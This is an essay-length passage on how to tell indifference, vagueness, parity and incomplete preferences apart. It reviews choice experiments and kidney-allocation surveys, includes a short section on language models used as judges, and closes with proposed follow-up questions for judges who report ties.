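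The order of the questions may matter too. If the freight job's pay rises slowly from $58,000, Nadia may keep choosing the school job well into the vague range, because no single raise gives her a clear reason to switch. If the pay falls slowly from $66,000, she may still choose the freight job at a salary where she earlier chose the school. Habit could have the same effect.

Competent judges who share Nadia's priorities should agree outside the vague range, but inside it they may disagree without either being wrong. If they disagree because they lack knowledge, at most one of them is right. An analyst can tell two judges that they disagree and ask whether one of them must be mistaken. If both say no, the comparison may be vague, but their answer also fits parity, because on Rabinowicz's account each may reasonably prefer a different job. If they start arguing about which job is better, they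 are treating the question as open, as Chang would expect, though they may be wrong to think it has an answer.

Messerli and Reuter's experiments don't separate vagueness from incommensurability, because two extra holidays could fail to break either kind of tie. An analyst might learn more by changing one of their questions. They asked people who had judged two careers tied how many extra days of holiday would make them choose one, but if the comparison is vague, there may be no exact number to give. The analyst could instead ask for the smallest improvement that might make one career better than the other and the smallest that definitely would. A wide gap between the answers would be consistent with either vagueness or missing knowledge, so the analyst should also ask whether any further fact would help to narrow it.

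An analyst can also supply the missing exchange rate and ask Nadia whether it settles which job is better for her. If she has to count a week's holiday as exactly $900, the school job's eight extra weeks are worth $7,200, and the freight job at $62,000 comes out $800 ahead. If she says that any rate near $900 would have done as well and that there is nothing more to find out, she is treating the comparison as vague. If she accepts the arithmetic but says she still has to work out which job is better, her answer fits Chang's description, but she could also give it if she thinks a week's holiday has an exact value that she doesn't yet know.

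## Reading ties from what people choose, postpone or leave to chance

So far Nadia has told the analyst how her jobs compare. Economists usually prefer to look at what people choose when something is at stake, but a single choice can't show that the chooser was undecided. If Nadia has to take one of the jobs and picks the freight job, she may prefer it, be indifferent between the two, or have no ranking of them.

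An analyst who records every forced choice as a preference can also end up with a contradiction. Suppose Nadia chooses the school job over the freight job when the freight job pays $62,600, but later chooses the freight job over the school job when it pays $62,000. Her choices form a cycle, because she prefers the freight job at the higher salary to the same job at the lower one. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) cites Luce and Raiffa's 1957 observation that people often contradict themselves this way when they force a choice between options they can't compare.

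### Comparing both options with a third

Someone who is indifferent between two options should treat them alike in every other comparison. In 2006 the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed using this idea to tell indifference from the lack of a ranking. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) explain and extend their method in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*.

Say that x beats y if a person always takes x when only x and y are on offer. She is indifferent between x and y if neither beats the other and, for every third option z:

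- x beats z exactly when y beats z.
- z beats x exactly when z beats y.

If neither x nor y beats the other but one of these conditions fails, she has no ranking of the two.

Suppose an agency makes Nadia the same offers many times, and she chooses as follows.

| Jobs on offer | What Nadia takes |
|---|---|
| Freight at $62,000, school | Sometimes one, sometimes the other |
| Freight at $62,600, school | Sometimes one, sometimes the other |
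| Freight at $62,000, freight at $62,600 | Always freight at $62,600 |
| All three | Freight at $62,600 or school, never freight at $62,000 |

Neither the $62,600 freight job nor the school job beats the other. But the $62,600 freight job beats the $62,000 one and the school job doesn't, so Nadia isn't indifferent between the school job and the $62,600 freight job. This is the small-improvement test applied to choices instead of stated ties.

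Nadia's choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, the usual standard of consistency. Call an option acceptable on a menu if she sometimes takes it from that menu. The axiom requires an option x on a menu to be acceptable if she has taken x when *some* option y that is acceptable on that menu was also available. Nadia sometimes takes the $62,000 freight job when the school job is available, and the school job is acceptable when all three jobs are available. So she should sometimes take the $62,000 freight job from the three, but she never does.

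Under Eliaz and Ok's weaker axiom, x must be acceptable if, for every acceptable option on the menu, Nadia has taken x at least once when that option was available. She has never taken the $62,000 freight job when the $62,600 one was available, so she is free to leave it out. Eliaz and Ok proved that people who satisfy this axiom choose as if they had a transitive, possibly incomplete ranking and were willing to take any option that nothing else on the menu beats.

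The test shows that someone isn't indifferent, but not why. By Eliaz and Ok's definition, Luce's coffee drinker has no ranking of two similar cups if she prefers only one of them to some sweeter third cup, even though she may just be unable to taste the difference between them. The test can also fail to detect a missing ranking. If the agency had never offered Nadia the $62,600 freight job, no third option would have separated the other two, and the test would have classed her as indifferent.

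#### When choices vary from day to day

An analyst rarely sees every option that a person would accept, so Ok and Tserenjigmid start from the probability that the person chooses each option from each menu. They then ask which of three explanations could account for the variation in those choices.

- Indifference: she has a complete ranking, and chooses at random among the options at the top.
- No strict preference: her ranking may be incomplete, and she chooses at random among the options that nothing on the menu beats.
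- Experimentation: she has a complete ranking and mostly takes her favorite, but sometimes tries something she ranks lower.

Suppose a diner likes soup best, then salad, then pizza, and on one visit in ten orders her second favorite of the dishes available. She sometimes orders pizza when it is offered with only soup or only salad, but never when all three are available. A lack of strict preference can't explain this, because if she strictly preferred neither soup nor salad to pizza, she should also sometimes order pizza when all three are available.

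The tests for indifference and for lack of strict preference depend only on whether a probability is above zero. Someone who chooses x 99 times in 100 and y once can pass as indifferent, though Ok and Tserenjigmid think she more likely prefers x and made a mistake. The problem is worst for the models that analysts fit most often, such as Bradley–Terry. That model gives each option some chance of winning every comparison, so a judge who follows it passes the test for indifference among all the options, whatever her utilities are. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore say that failing a test shows that a person has some other motive, but passing doesn't rule one out.

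### Paying to postpone the choice

An indifferent person has no reason to give up anything for more time to choose. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used this idea to look for incomplete preferences between lotteries and sums of cash. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe the experiment, a person could either commit to a slightly improved version of the lottery or the cash, or keep both original options open and choose between them a week later. Danan and Ziegelmeyer took keeping both open as a sign of incomplete preferences, and they concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete".

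Cettolin and Riedl (2015) point out in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* that the conclusion depends on a link between having no ranking and wanting to keep one's options open. A taste for flexibility could explain the same behavior. Someone may prefer the lottery today but expect to learn within the week whether she will need cash for a repair. She could sensibly give up a little money to wait, even though she can rank the options at every moment.

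#### The headset experiments

Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews with five headsets of similar price. Each participant saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. Some had to pick a headset every time, while others could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each participant, who made a final choice from it. One participant in four won the chosen headset.

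| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | £7 | £8 |
| Cost to a winner of having postponed | £1 | £0.50 |
| Cost to a winner of switching headsets | £4 | £6 |
| Chance to try the headsets before the final choice | Yes | No |
| People analyzed | 161 | 121 |

Of the 154 people who were allowed to postpone, 54 (35%) did so at least once, and on average they postponed on nearly half of the menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues fitted two models to these people's choices. In the first, a person ranks all five headsets and always takes the best available. In the second, a person may leave some pairs unranked, and postpones unless one headset beats everything else on the menu. One participant picked headset V over W and Y, and also picked Z over W and Y, but postponed whenever V and Z appeared together. The second model explains these choices if the participant had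 not ranked V against Z.

For 81% of the people who postponed, the model with gaps fitted better than the complete ranking did. This is not very impressive, because a person who ranks everything never pays to postpone, so every postponement counts as an error for the complete ranking. It is more impressive that the model with gaps fitted 30% of these people without error.

Postponing could again reflect a taste for flexibility. A participant who thought she might change her mind had a reason to risk 50 pence now to avoid paying £6 later, even if she had a clear favorite. In the first experiment, she might also have wanted to try the headsets first. People postponed about as often in the second experiment, where they couldn't try them, so curiosity probably wasn't the main cause. But in the first experiment, 58 people postponed when the menu had only one headset, so they can't have been torn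 between headsets. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the analysis, but the second experiment had no one-headset menus to identify such people, so its analysis may include them.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues also asked whether people contradict themselves less when they don't have to choose. Of the people who had to choose every time, 57% were fully consistent, compared with 71% of those who could postpone (p = 0.018). But the people who could postpone made fewer choices, so they had fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus. This reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4.

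Among the third of participants who described themselves as most indecisive in a personality questionnaire, 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could postpone. For the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. This offers some further support for the idea that the contradictions came from forcing people to choose between headsets they couldn't rank, although part of the difference may again come from the smaller number of choices.

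### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl asked 55 people in Maastricht to choose between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. A participant won €15 if the computer later picked her choice for payment and a ball of her color came out. The choices were arranged in a list. Urn A's contents were known and went from 100 winning balls in the first row to none in the last, in steps of five. Urn B's contents were unknown but the same in every row. In each row she could choose urn A, urn B, or "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device picked one for her.

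Urn A gets slightly worse with every row, so the list works like a series of small-improvement tests. Someone who considers urn B exactly as good as a 45% chance of winning can be indifferent in only one row. But someone who thinks urn B's chance of winning lies anywhere between 33% and 47% may be unable to rank the urns in the rows where urn A offers 35%, 40% or 45%. After dropping 20 people who had made plainly bad choices at the ends of the list, Cettolin and Riedl found that 17 of the remaining 35 left more than one row to chance.

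They ran two further experiments to check this reading. In one, a certain payment of €7.50 replaced urn B, and 90% of people chose the random option at most once. They should have chosen it as they did before if the cause was carelessness or ignoring small differences in the odds. In the other, urn B was used again with a prize of €20, and people again chose the random option, this time in rows where urn A was better than before. A range of beliefs about urn B predicts this pattern. A discrimination threshold that is larger for unfamiliar pairs predicts much the same, because a known urn may be harder to compare with an unknown one than with a sum of money.

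Cettolin and Riedl assume that a person with complete preferences puts a single value on urn B and gains nothing by mixing it with urn A. But people may simply like to randomize. In an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, cited by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people given the same choice several times often chose differently, and many would pay a small amount to have the choice made at random. In a follow-up published in 2019, Cettolin and Riedl offered people the random option at a small price. Of those who had used it more than once, half always refused to pay and about a third always paid. Cettolin and Riedl took refusal as a sign of incomplete preferences and payment as a sign that people liked to randomize.

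#### When people pay for the coin flip

In *Indifference or indecisiveness*, Qiu and Ong (2017) drew the opposite conclusion from people's willingness to pay. They had 100 people play an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split €20 and the other either accepts or rejects the proposal, in which case both get nothing. Players first made ordinary choices, and could then set a probability instead, such as a 40% chance of accepting. In each role, 46 of the 50 players randomized at least once. On average, those who randomized did so for just over half of the possible splits.

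The computer then drew one split for each of the 50 receivers, and each said how much she would pay, up to €2, to use her random choice instead of a plain yes or no. Of the 31 who had set a probability between 0% and 100% for that split, 20 would pay something, compared with one of the other 19.

Qiu and Ong explain this by supposing that a receiver has two motives, money and fairness, and no settled way to combine them. In one of their examples, an unequal offer has the following value under each motive.

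| | Money | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | 0.2 |
| Reject | 0 | 0.8 |

Accepting is better for money and rejecting is better for fairness, so the receiver has no ranking of the two answers. If she still has to choose, she might be cautious and judge each plan by the motive it serves worse. Accepting then scores 0.2 and rejecting scores 0. Tossing a fair coin to decide scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on money and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 on fairness, so its worse score is also 0.5. She does better by tossing the coin than by choosing either answer outright, and would pay to be able to toss it.

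Since this rule gives every plan one score, it ranks every pair of plans. A receiver who always follows it behaves like someone with complete preferences and a taste for randomizing, so we can't tell from her choices whether she adopted the rule because she couldn't rank the original options. She may have a simpler reason to randomize. If she accepts a low offer half the time, she halves the proposer's expected gain and still has a chance of getting some money. The fact that these receivers paid is good evidence that they weren't indifferent between accepting and rejecting, but weaker evidence that they couldn't rank the two.

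### Separating indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences

*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students at the University of Toronto saw two shapes and could bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Each round had three questions.

1. What chance of winning the prize is worth as much to you as a bet on the left shape? The participant could give one number or a range. If the computer later drew a chance inside her range, a coin flip decided whether she got that chance or the bet.
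2. What chance is worth as much as a bet on the right shape? The same rules applied.
3. Do you want to bet on the left shape, bet on the right shape, or mix the two bets in proportions of your choice?

If a participant values each bet at exactly 50%, she is indifferent and may as well mix them. She may also mix them as a hedge, if she has so little idea which shape is larger that she values either bet at only 40%. An even mix wins half the time whichever shape is larger, so she prefers it to either bet. Economists call such preferences *convex*, meaning that if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of the two.

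Hedging can't explain every answer, however. Suppose the participant gives a range of 45–55% for both bets.

1. By including 55% in her range for the left shape, she has chosen a coin flip between the left bet and a 55% chance over simply having the 55% chance. If her preferences are complete, the coin flip must be at least as good for her as the 55% chance. The same is true for the right bet.
2. If her preferences are also convex, an even mixture of the two coin flips must be at least as good as the 55% chance.
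3. In that mixture, she has the 55% chance half the time and an even mix of the two bets the other half. The mix of bets wins 50% of the time whichever shape is larger, so altogether she wins 52.5% of the time.
4. A 52.5% chance is worse than a 55% chance, which contradicts step 2.

A participant with incomplete preferences avoids the contradiction at step 1. She can choose the coin flip without thinking it at least as good as the 55% chance, because she may not rank the two.

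Participants mixed the two bets in 1,643 of the 2,616 rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of those rounds, and convex preferences another 38%. No complete and convex preferences could explain the answers in the remaining 30%, which Halevy and colleagues attribute to incomplete preferences. They regard 30% as a cautious estimate, since people with incomplete preferences may also give answers that happen to fit complete ones.

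Relying on this figure requires assuming that people with complete preferences don't dislike mixing, obey a weak form of transitivity, and answer each question separately. Carelessness is the most obvious rival explanation. Most answers that conflicted with convex preferences did so because the third answer didn't fit the first two, and moving a slider too far could easily cause such a mismatch. Halevy and colleagues included three easy rounds to check for carelessness. Among the 114 people who got all three right, the figure in the other nine rounds was still 26%, so carelessness probably accounts for only a small part of it.

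Two rounds show what makes options difficult to rank. One had a pair of squares and the other a pair of rectangles, with almost the same areas. Participants picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But half of them valued both bets at exactly 50% for the squares, compared with only 18% for the rectangles. The share who gave at least one range was 32% for the squares and 54% for the rectangles. People can compare squares by looking at one side of each, but to compare rectangles they have to weigh height against width, much as Nadia has to weigh pay against holiday.

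But one shape was larger, and everybody would rather have the prize than not. These participants had no ranking because they didn't know which shape was larger, and they could have found out with a ruler. Economists call preferences incomplete in this case too, so their figures shouldn't be taken as estimates of how often options are incomparable or on a par.

### Selecting more than one option

People can also show indifference by selecting several options at once. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, gave 138 people 50 menus of two, three or four items and let them select as many as they liked. Each item was a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total. The computer later drew one menu for each person. Someone who had selected only some of its items could take one of these and keep all of their cash payment, or take something else and lose part of the payment. Someone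 who had selected every item received one at random.

Someone who ranks all the items and isn't indifferent between any of them shouldn't select everything, because she might receive an item she likes less. Participants selected both items on 16% of the two-item menus, and 71% selected everything on at least one menu.

Gerasimou compared each person's selections with those of someone who has a complete ranking, with or without ties. For 100 of the 138 people, the best-fitting ranking had at most 15 mismatches with their 50 selections. In 10,000 simulations of people who selected at random, every ranking had at least 25 mismatches. Of the 100 people, 83% had at least one tie in their best-fitting ranking.

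These ties may not all have been cases of indifference. The incentives work as intended only for a person who has a complete ranking. Someone who can't rank two gift-card pairs may also select both to leave the choice to chance. On a menu of three, she can select two and postpone the choice between them without penalty, so she would also select both if she values flexibility.

A model that allows ties but no gaps also misdescribes such a person. If Nadia could select jobs in this way, she would select both the school job and a freight job when offered that pair, but only the better-paid of two freight jobs. Under the closest complete rankings, one of her answers counts as a mistake, although every answer correctly reports what she would accept.

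### Letting a model choose on the judge's behalf

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Nielsen and Rigotti gave people a reason to admit that they had no ranking. More than 1,300 online participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day on some future date would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. For each pair, participants could say which gamble they preferred, that they were indifferent, or that they didn't know.

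Nielsen and Rigotti used each participant's answers to estimate her preferences. They paid her with the gamble that the estimate predicted she would choose in a question she never saw. If she said that she didn't know, they left that comparison out of the estimate. So she had a reason to answer when she had a preference, and to say that she didn't know when a guess might lead the estimate to choose badly for her. Anyone who learns a person's utilities in order to act for them could offer that person a similar incentive.

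In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know how they ranked a pair. These people said so in only about 7% of their comparisons, or about 3% of all comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mostly unsure of their own attitude to risk, rather than of how likely the word of the day was to be a verb. Among people who said they were unsure of that probability, 43% reported at least one unranked pair, but so did 36% of those who said they were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told people the exact probability, the share who reported an unranked pair was the same.

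The method assumes that people say they don't know exactly when they have no ranking. Participants took longest over the comparisons they answered this way, so they probably weren't skipping questions to save effort. But Halevy and colleagues object that the payment doesn't strictly reward honest answers. They also point out that a participant has no way to teach the model to randomize. If she would rather toss a coin between two gambles than have either one, she may say she doesn't know, although she knows what she wants.

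Nielsen and Rigotti also had people make the same comparisons with no way to avoid choosing. This time, 95% of people reversed at least one of their earlier rankings. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret such reversals as signs of incomplete preferences that people hadn't reported. The 95% figure is much less informative than the 39%, because a 5% chance of a slip on each of 50 comparisons would be enough for 92% of people to slip at least once. People did reverse themselves most often on the same comparisons that others said they couldn't rank, which is some evidence for their interpretation. But people may also slip most often on comparisons that are merely difficult.

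### Comparing the estimates

| Experiment | What the researchers observed | Assumption that links it to the preference | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danan and Ziegelmeyer | People gave up money to postpone a choice | People keep options open because they can't rank them | Taste for flexibility |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | 35% of 154 people postponed at least once | People postpone when no option beats all the others | Taste for flexibility, or wanting more information |
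| Cettolin and Riedl | 17 of 35 people left more than one row to chance | People who rank every pair gain nothing from mixing | Hedging, or a threshold that depends on the pair |
| Qiu and Ong | 92 of 100 people randomized at least once | People randomize because their motives conflict | Taste for randomizing, or partial punishment of the proposer |
| Halevy and colleagues | 30% of the rounds with mixing fitted no complete and convex preferences | People with complete preferences don't dislike mixing | Careless answers |
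| Gerasimou | 83% of 100 people had a tie in their best-fitting ranking | People select everything only when indifferent | Selecting both options because they can't rank them |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, in about 3% of all comparisons | People say so only when they have no ranking | Wanting to randomize, which the model can't learn |

The figures vary partly because they count different things. The share of people who do something at least once rises with the number of questions, so Qiu and Ong's 92% and Nielsen and Rigotti's 3% needn't conflict. The figures also depend on the task. When Nielsen and Rigotti made their gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who reported an unranked pair rose from 39% to 76%.

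An analyst deciding how to treat a set of tied labels would want to know what share of the ties has each cause. Halevy and colleagues come closest to answering this, but only for bets on shapes. Choices like Nadia's may well produce less indifference, since options as different as hers are rarely exactly equal.

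## Asking judges why they did not choose

An analyst who is unsure what a tied label means can ask the judge why she gave it. McElfresh and colleagues tried to infer their participants' reasons from the pattern of answers to the kidney questions, rather than asking for them. Their data show how much information is missing when a participant answers only "flip a coin".

In the pilot survey, neither leaving out the coin flips nor splitting them evenly reproduced the votes of people who had to choose. The results for individual questions suggest that no other fixed rule would have worked either.

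| Question | Asked for a coin flip (of 62) | Chose the more popular patient when forced (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 (56%) | 54 (90%) |
| 13 | 29 (47%) | 55 (92%) |
| 1 | 26 (42%) | 38 (63%) |
| 4 | 9 (15%) | 42 (70%) |
| 6 | 7 (11%) | 57 (95%) |

Across all 15 questions, the correlation between the number of flips and the size of the forced majority is almost exactly zero. If people flipped mainly in close cases, flips would be most common where the forced vote was most evenly divided.

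If the two groups were alike, about 56 of the 62 people would have chosen the popular patient on question 10 had they not been allowed to flip. Only 22 did, so nearly all of the 35 who flipped must have leaned toward that patient. On question 1, the same calculation suggests that only about 8 of the 26 people who flipped leaned toward the popular patient, although with groups this small an even split is also possible. McElfresh and colleagues' significance test probably overstates the evidence, because it treats all the answers as independent even though each person gave 15. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the result on question 10.

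McElfresh and colleagues describe a case that may explain such results. Two patients are identical, except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When people have to choose, they overwhelmingly pick the one who drinks less, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. They can see the difference but may think it's too slight to decide who lives. A person who opts for the coin is telling us how she wants the matter settled, which can differ from her view of whose claim is stronger.

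### Fitting a reason to each participant

In the second study, each participant compared 40 random pairs of patients. After excluding people who gave a kidney to a patient described as already dead, McElfresh and colleagues had 132 people who had the option to flip a coin and 132 who did not. They then excluded 26 people from the first group who never flipped, leaving 106.

They then fitted five models, each based on a different reason for flipping. In every model, a patient's utility u is a weighted sum of age, drinks and dependents, and each possible answer gets a score.

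| Reason for flipping | Score for choosing patient a over b | Score for the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| The difference is small | u(a) − u(b) | λ |
| The difference is large | u(a) − u(b) | 2 × (size of the difference) − λ |
| Both claims are weak | u(a) | λ |
| Both claims are strong | u(a) | 2 × (the lower utility) − λ |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | a's smallest advantage over b on any feature | λ |

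The number λ is a threshold that differs from person to person. An advantage on a feature can be negative, so in the last model a patient who is much younger but drinks more gets a low score. The scores give the probability of each answer:

P(answer) = exp(score of that answer) / (sum of exp(score) over all three answers)

Suppose λ is 1 in the small-difference model. If the two patients have equal utility, the scores are 0, 0 and 1, and the participant flips 58% of the time. If a's utility is higher by 2, the scores are 2, −2 and 1. She then chooses a 72% of the time and flips 27% of the time.

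For each participant, McElfresh and colleagues searched for the weights and threshold that made a random half of the 40 answers most probable, then tested the result on the other half. They assumed that people who wanted to flip a coin but couldn't would either pick a patient at random or reconsider until they favored one. They also fitted three models for comparison: a standard logit model, random answering and a small neural network.

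The table shows how many people each model fitted best. The last column converts the median test score into the probability the model typically gave to a participant's actual answer.

| Model | Best fit, coin flip allowed (106 people) | Best fit, forced choice (132 people) | Typical probability of the actual answer, coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 26 | 43% |
| Large difference | 11 | 31 | 41% |
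| Both claims weak | 8 | 1 | 41% |
| Both claims strong | 22 | 1 | 44% |
| Neither better on every feature | 0 | 2 | 39% |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 | 41% |
| Random answering | 1 | 6 | 33% |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 | 32% |

McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people flip for different reasons. That is plausible, but the fits are weak evidence for any one person's reason. Guessing evenly among three answers would give each a probability of 33%, and the five models reach only 39–44%. Twenty answers are also very few for estimating three weights and a threshold, especially if the participant flipped only once or twice. The neural network was the best fit for more people than any other model, but it did badly on the typical participant, which McElfresh and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

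The success of the large-difference model surprised the researchers, since it seems odd to flip a coin when one claim is much stronger. In the forced group, the explanation may be technical. Both difference models score a by u(a) − u(b) and b by u(b) − u(a), so the two scores differ by twice the gap in utility. In the models of weak and strong claims, they differ by the gap itself. Because the search limited every weight to between −1 and 1, the difference models could represent sharper preferences than the others. The small-difference and large-difference models had the same median test score in that group, so the forced answers hardly distinguish them. Among people who could flip a coin, the large-difference model was the best fit for only 11. A few of them may have wanted to keep badly disadvantaged patients from always losing, but each person gave so few answers that the model may have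 fitted some of them best by chance.

The strong-claims model also overlaps with the small-difference model. Its formula gives the coin flip the highest score only if the weaker claim exceeds λ by more than the gap between the two claims, so the model predicts flips when both claims are strong and fairly close. Flanigan and Si describe their notion of conflict, in which strong priorities favor opposite options, as a hybrid of the two models. Their notion of indifference is close to the weak-claims model.

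The last of the five models performed worst, which suggests mainly that participants were willing to trade one feature against another. The model uses only the feature on which a patient does worst, so being 40 years younger can't make up for one extra drink. Its poor performance doesn't show that participants never felt torn.

McElfresh and colleagues found similar weights under all the models, with and without the coin flip, which is reassuring for an analyst who mainly wants the weights. People generally favored younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependents. The reason for a tie was much harder to infer than the priorities behind the other answers.

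### When people cannot rank their own lives

"Don't know" is a more natural answer than a coin flip when someone compares possible lives for herself. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) analyzes answers from 2,050 Dutch adults who compared their own lives with lives that had perfect health and social relations but less income.

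Each comparison halved the range of incomes still in question. Someone with €1,800 a month first compared her own life with a perfectly healthy and sociable life on €900. If she preferred her own life, the next offer was €1,350, and if she preferred the alternative, it was €450. The questions continued for up to ten rounds, stopping early if she answered "Don't know".

Of these people, 26% said "Don't know" at some point, and 18% had done so by the fourth round. Someone who was indifferent at one exact income, or who couldn't notice differences under €10, would usually answer several more questions before reaching an offer that close. So exact equality and very small thresholds probably explain few of the early "Don't know" answers.

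People also took longer over the rounds in which they said "Don't know", and those in better health, whose own lives were closer to the alternative, said it less often. Burone and Decancq take this as evidence that the choice was really difficult. But people who found the questions unclear were also more likely to say "Don't know", so some may have been unsure what the questions meant. Saying "Don't know" also ended the rounds, so some may have said it to finish sooner, although someone in a hurry would be unlikely to have taken longer to answer.

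Burone and Decancq don't claim to know why people did not choose. They list as possible reasons difficulty with unfamiliar trade-offs, preferences that are not fully formed, and values that are fundamentally incommensurable. As they describe the procedure, people could choose either life or say "Don't know", with no separate answer for lives that were equally good. The questions stopped there, so we can't tell whether a slightly higher income in one life would have broken the tie.

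The range that remains can affect who counts as badly off. Burone and Decancq measure a person's well-being by the income that would make the perfectly healthy and sociable life as good as her own. If her answers leave a range, they combine its ends:

well-being = (1 − α) × lower end + α × upper end

For a range from €400 to €1,400, this gives €400 if α is 0 and €1,400 if α is 1. With α at 0, 65% of the worst-off tenth had answered "Don't know", and their average income was not especially low, while with α at 1 only 20% had given that answer. Burone and Decancq prove that this formula follows from four axioms, but one assumes a fixed, linear trade-off between the two ends, and none of them determines α. An analyst who knew why someone had said "Don't know" would have a better basis for choosing α. If the person had misread the question, for instance, a wide range would not be evidence about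 her life.

### Language models as judges

Asking a language model to answer in people's place costs little, but the model can fail to report ties. Dickerson and colleagues gave models from 2024 and 2025 fourteen of the kidney comparisons, 60 times each, with "flip a coin" as a third answer. The models rarely chose it. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 never chose it at either the lowest or the highest *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose it almost every time at the highest temperature, but much of their output was gibberish. Newer models may behave differently.

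Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers also depended on the setup. When Dickerson and colleagues removed the earlier questions from the conversation, it always flipped in two of the cases where the patients differed only in drinking. A person who forgot the earlier questions might also change her answers, but here the change is weak evidence about how the two patients compare.

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller models on 3,960 answers from the second kidney study. Before training, none of these models flipped. Afterward they flipped often, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the people's flips. In the pilot survey, people flipped 30% of the time. If they did so here too, a model flipping at random at that rate would make 70% of its flips where the person had chosen a patient and miss 70% of the people's flips. So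 the models had learned to flip, but perhaps learned little about which cases lead people to flip.

Showing larger models 20 of a person's earlier answers didn't reliably help either. The models correctly predicted 43–54% of the person's remaining answers, while a simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 answers correctly predicted 71%. An analyst who wants to know when a particular person will report a tie should therefore ask that person or, failing that, fit a model to their answers.

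### Which answers to offer

Dickerson and colleagues tried four alternatives to "flip a coin" on the models, which are a useful start. But someone who answers that both patients deserve the kidney may still think that one deserves it more. None of the four fits a judge who is torn between a younger patient and one with children, or who wants somebody else to decide.

It is better to begin by asking judges two separate questions. The first is about value: "Judging by everything you know about them, which patient has the stronger claim?" The second is about action: "How should the kidney be allocated?" Here judges can choose patient A, choose patient B, leave it to chance, or leave the decision to someone else. For Nadia, the questions would be which job is better for her overall and which she would take today.

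Suppose a judge wants to flip a coin between two patients, even though she says A has the stronger claim. The analyst can ask her what a doctor should do in her place. If she says the doctor should flip a coin too, she probably thinks both patients deserve an equal chance. If she says the doctor should choose A, she probably didn't want the responsibility of choosing. In both cases she has ranked the claims, and counting her coin flip as half a vote for each patient would discard that ranking.

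A judge who names neither option in answer to the first question should see a list of reasons, in random order, and be free to pick more than one:

- They are exactly equal, so any improvement to one, however small, would make it better.
- They are too close for me to tell which is better.
- I would need to know more about them.
- Each is better in some ways, and I can't say which is better overall.
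- Neither is good enough for me to want to compare them.
- I do have a view, but I would rather not give it.
- Something else (please explain).

The first reason spells out what equality implies because people often say "equal" when they mean "close". The list doesn't include the terms "incomparability", "parity" or "vagueness" because few judges know them, and those who do may disagree about what they mean.

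A fixed list of reasons can still leave out a judge's real reason for a tie. An analyst should therefore ask the first few judges to explain their ties in their own words, and revise the list if their explanations don't fit it.

### Follow-up questions

One reason on its own is weak evidence, since people can be wrong about why they hesitated. A few more questions can check it:

1. If she needs to know more, ask which fact would help. Then supply it, or ask her to assume it, first in favor of one option and then of the other.
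2. Improve each option slightly in turn, as in the two-sided improvement test, with unrelated questions in between.
3. If the tie survives both improvements, ask whether a reasonable person could prefer the first option, and whether one could prefer the second.
4. Ask whether an exact exchange rate between the competing features would settle the matter, and whether there is anything left to find out.
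5. Ask which option she would pick if she had to, and how confident she is that it is better.

The forced choice comes last because, once she has picked an option, she may answer later questions in a way that justifies her pick.

| Reason she gives | What the follow-ups show | Most likely reading | How clear is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal | A slight improvement to either option breaks the tie | Equally good | Fairly clear, though a gap smaller than the improvement is possible |
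| Exactly equal | The tie survives an improvement that she recognizes | None | **Ambiguous**: she may use "equal" loosely or be repeating herself |
| Too close to tell | The tie survives an improvement to one option but not to the other | Difference too small to notice | Fairly clear |
| Needs to know more | She names a fact, and learning it breaks the tie | Missing knowledge | Fairly clear, unless the fact is a large advantage that would break almost any tie |
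| Each better in some ways | The tie survives both improvements, and a reasonable person could prefer either option | On a par | **Ambiguous**: also fits Raz's incomparability, vagueness or a hidden ranking |
| Each better in some ways | The tie survives both improvements, and nobody should prefer either option or be indifferent | Incomparable, in Rabinowicz's sense | Fairly clear, if she understood the question |
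| Each better in some ways | Several exchange rates would do equally well, and she thinks there is nothing more to find out | Vague | **Ambiguous**: also fits parity |
| Neither good enough | She ranks them when she has to pick one | Both options too poor | Clear; record the ranking separately |
| Would rather not say | She says which option someone else should choose | Unwilling to take responsibility | Clear |
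| Something else, or no reason | The answers follow no pattern | None | **Ambiguous**: leave the tie unexplained |

The most important ambiguity is in the fifth row, where Nadia's answers would probably fall. More questions of this kind are unlikely to resolve it, because supporters of the rival readings would expect her to give much the same answers.

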